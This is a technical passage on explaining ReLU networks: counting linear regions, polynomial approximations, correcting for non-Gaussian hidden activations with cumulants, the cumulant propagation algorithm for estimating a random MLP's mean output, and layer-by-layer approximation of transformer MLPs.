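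Exact counts of linear regions exist only for very small networks. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counted every region over inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1, for networks trained on MNIST with two hidden layers and 22 units in total. The counts covered ten trained networks for each way of dividing the units between the layers. Plate and colleagues cite work of this kind to support their observation that trained networks typically have fewer regions than the theoretical limits allow.

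Listing every region of a larger network takes too long. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) instead estimates the number by sampling patterns of active units. Sudjianto and colleagues counted only the regions that contain data, which is easier, but that count cannot exceed the number of cases. The count for their credit network came close to that limit, so the network may have far more regions in total.

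A small number of regions is also only indirect evidence that a low-degree polynomial will fit, and the direct evidence is more limited. The digit classifier that a quadratic fitted well had only one hidden layer. The almost linear Covertype network had three, but its training had probably kept it simple. The networks with up to seven hidden layers were trained on quadratic data. Much deeper image classifiers have estimated mean dimensions of about 8, which is too high for a description in terms of single inputs and pairs.

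Theory gives a reason to expect trained networks to avoid the worst cases. Malach and Yehudai (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if shallow networks can approximate it at least weakly. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* notes that a result of this kind makes Telgarsky's function hard to learn by gradient methods, even though a small deep network can represent it. So a trained network is unlikely to compute the tent function repeated over many layers.

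But an approximation that is only slightly better than a constant counts as "weak", and it would be useless as an explanation. The theorem also concerns shallow networks, not low-degree polynomials. Gradient descent found the networks trained on modular addition without special help, yet they had almost no low-order structure. More encouragingly, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* cites work by Ba and Caruana in which shallow networks learned to imitate deep ones. A shallow imitation is easier to approximate than the deep original, though we then have to check two approximations instead of one.

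### Hidden activations are not Gaussian

Belrose and Rigg's formulas stop at the first hidden layer because they need normally distributed potentials. Adding one more unit to the example network, so that it outputs ReLU(f) instead of f, shows the problem with going further. With standard normal inputs, f has mean 0 and variance 1.363. If f were normal, the average of ReLU(f) would be 0.466, but the true average is 0.399. A discrepancy is expected because f is exactly zero on a quarter of all inputs, while a normal variable has probability zero of being exactly zero.

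The error in the coefficients is more serious. Stein's lemma, applied as if f and the inputs were jointly normal, gives

Cov(ReLU(f), x1) = Cov(f, x1)·½ = 0

and a coefficient of ½ for x2. The true coefficients are the average slopes of ReLU(f), and these are ¼ for x1 and ½ for x2. In the original network, the opposite effects of x1 in the top and bottom wedges cancel. The output is negative in the bottom wedge, so the new ReLU removes the effect there. Part of the interaction has become a main effect of x1, and no calculation based only on means and covariances can detect this.

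The weighted sums in a wide layer may still be nearly normal if no small group of units dominates them, for the same reason that the total of many dice rolls is nearly normal. Random weights tend to meet this condition, but training can break it by concentrating weight on a few units or making many units respond together.

### Tracking the distribution with cumulants

One fix is to record how far the activations depart from normality and account for it at the next layer. The cumulants of the activations are convenient for this. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and all higher-order ones are zero if the activations are jointly normal.

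In the example, f and x1 have mean zero, so the third-order cumulant of f, f and x1 is simply the average of f²·x1, which is 1.13. Its contribution to the estimated coefficient of x1 is half of this, multiplied by the normal density of f at zero, where the ReLU bends:

½ · 1.13 · 0.342 = 0.19

The estimate rises from 0 to 0.19, much closer to the true ¼. Further cumulants can supply further corrections.

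*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the Alignment Research Center, turns this idea into an algorithm called cumulant propagation. It estimates a network's average output from the weights alone, in four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For standard normal inputs, only the variances are nonzero.
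2. At each set of weighted sums, combine the cumulants using the weights. This step is exact.
3. At each activation function, use an expansion in Hermite polynomials to compute the new cumulants from the old ones, up to a chosen order K. This step is approximate because it ignores everything above that order.
4. At the output, return the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated mean.

With K = 2, step 3 multiplies the covariance between two units by the average slopes of their activation functions, the same slopes that appear in Belrose and Rigg's linear coefficients. In wide networks, the terms this ignores are small for pairs of different units, because their covariances shrink as the width grows. A unit's own variance doesn't shrink, so the algorithm uses separate, more accurate formulas for terms that involve the same unit repeatedly. When the researchers removed these formulas and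 a related adjustment, the error stopped falling with width.

The guarantees cover networks in which every layer, including the input and output, has the same width n. The weights are random, independent and normal with variance 2/n, the inputs are standard normal, and the activation functions are polynomials. The number of hidden layers stays fixed as n grows. Under these assumptions, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε², and the basic algorithm matches this. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of about n. Both results are averages over random weights, so the algorithms can do worse on a particular network.

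The experiments used ReLU networks with random weights, widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. The researchers measured each estimate's error against an average over about 17 billion samples. The method is exact with one hidden layer. At width 256, the compact versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could increase the error.

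The researchers conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, which roughly fits their measurements. At K = 3, doubling the depth would then multiply this upper limit by 8, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth. Memory is also a constraint. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries, and one of fourth-order cumulants has 4.3 billion.

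A larger limitation for explaining a network is that the method returns only an average output and doesn't describe how the output depends on the inputs. One could try to obtain the coefficients of a polynomial by also tracking the cumulants between each unit and each input, as in the calculation for x1 above, but the paper does not do this.

The method's guarantees also do not extend to trained networks, because their weights are not independent. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising an estimate of the error instead of the error measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the trained network's weights were no longer random. The researchers suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect that finding the structured part will require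 information about how training proceeded.

### Approximating one layer at a time

Another option is to describe each layer as a function of the layer before it, which means giving up a single formula for the whole network. This keeps the degrees from multiplying, so each description can stay short. The ten-layer tent network, which needs a polynomial of degree 1,024 to describe it from end to end, can be described layer by layer as folding the interval in half ten times.

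In a transformer, the natural pieces to approximate are the fully connected parts, each of which has a single hidden layer. Belrose and Rigg propose approximating these with quadratics, but did not test the idea. Each part takes a vector from the residual stream, the running total that the layers pass along, and adds its output back to the stream. If the stream has d dimensions, a quadratic approximation has d outputs with d eigenvectors each. For d = 768, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, that is 589,824 eigenvector directions per layer. Belrose and Rigg hope that many of these directions will have a recognisable meaning, such as support for particular next words. Whipp's measurements are a reason for caution, since adding a limited number of products to a linear approximation rarely helped.

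The inputs to these parts are hidden activations, so the normality assumption is doubtful. It is safer to fit the approximations and measure their error on recorded activations. Even then, a high R² at each layer doesn't guarantee a good approximation of the whole network, as the composed quadratics showed. To test each approximation under realistic conditions, one can replace one layer at a time in the real network and measure how much the final output changes. Replacing several layers at once also tests whether their errors accumulate.

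Two networks that compute the same function can also get completely different layer-by-layer descriptions, which removes one of the original reasons to use approximation.

The main problem is that a layer-by-layer description explains the output in terms of hidden units rather than the original inputs. A bank that asks why a network rejected an applicant learns that unit 17 of the third layer was high and unit 40 was low, and must then ask what those units respond to. NN2Poly partly solves this by producing a polynomial in the original inputs for every hidden unit as it works toward the output. Morala and colleagues suggest using these polynomials to study what each layer has learned. They can be short and accurate for early layers, but their degree and error grow in later layers because they have passed through many activation functions.
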